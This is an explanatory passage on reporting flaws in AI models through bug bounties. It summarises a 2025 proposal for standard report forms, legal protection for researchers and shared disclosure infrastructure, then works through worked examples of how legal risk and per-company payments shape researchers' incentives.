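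*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed three changes to how flaws in AI models are reported. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and sort reports more easily. Developers would accept reports about a much wider range of flaws than most bounties cover, and would protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to the developers and other organisations that the flaw affects.

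Legal protection could increase the number of searchers without a larger prize. Suppose each researcher in the free-entry example believes there is a 1% chance of a legal dispute costing $50,000. This adds $500 to the expected cost of searching, which was $1,000. Only 11 people would then search instead of 22, and coverage would fall from 90% to 69%. If researchers believed a promise of legal protection, coverage would return to 90%.

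Standard forms help with triage, but reviewers still have to decide which flaws deserve attention first. A broader scope would bring in more reports, and many bounties already receive too many. Shared infrastructure also gives more people access to methods that may still work, so it would need rules about who can read the details. Perhaps developers would receive the full report and the public would learn only that a flaw exists.

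Bounty payments can also discourage finders from sharing what they found. Suppose a method breaks three companies' models, and each company offers $25,000 for a flaw it doesn't already know about. A finder who reports to all three separately could collect $75,000. If the first company to receive the report passes it on, the other two have no reason to pay, and the finder gets only $25,000. A finder who expects this may delay reporting or insist on confidentiality, which leaves some of the models exposed for longer. The companies could remove this incentive by agreeing in advance that each will pay its usual reward for a flaw that affects it, even if it learned of the flaw from a competitor.
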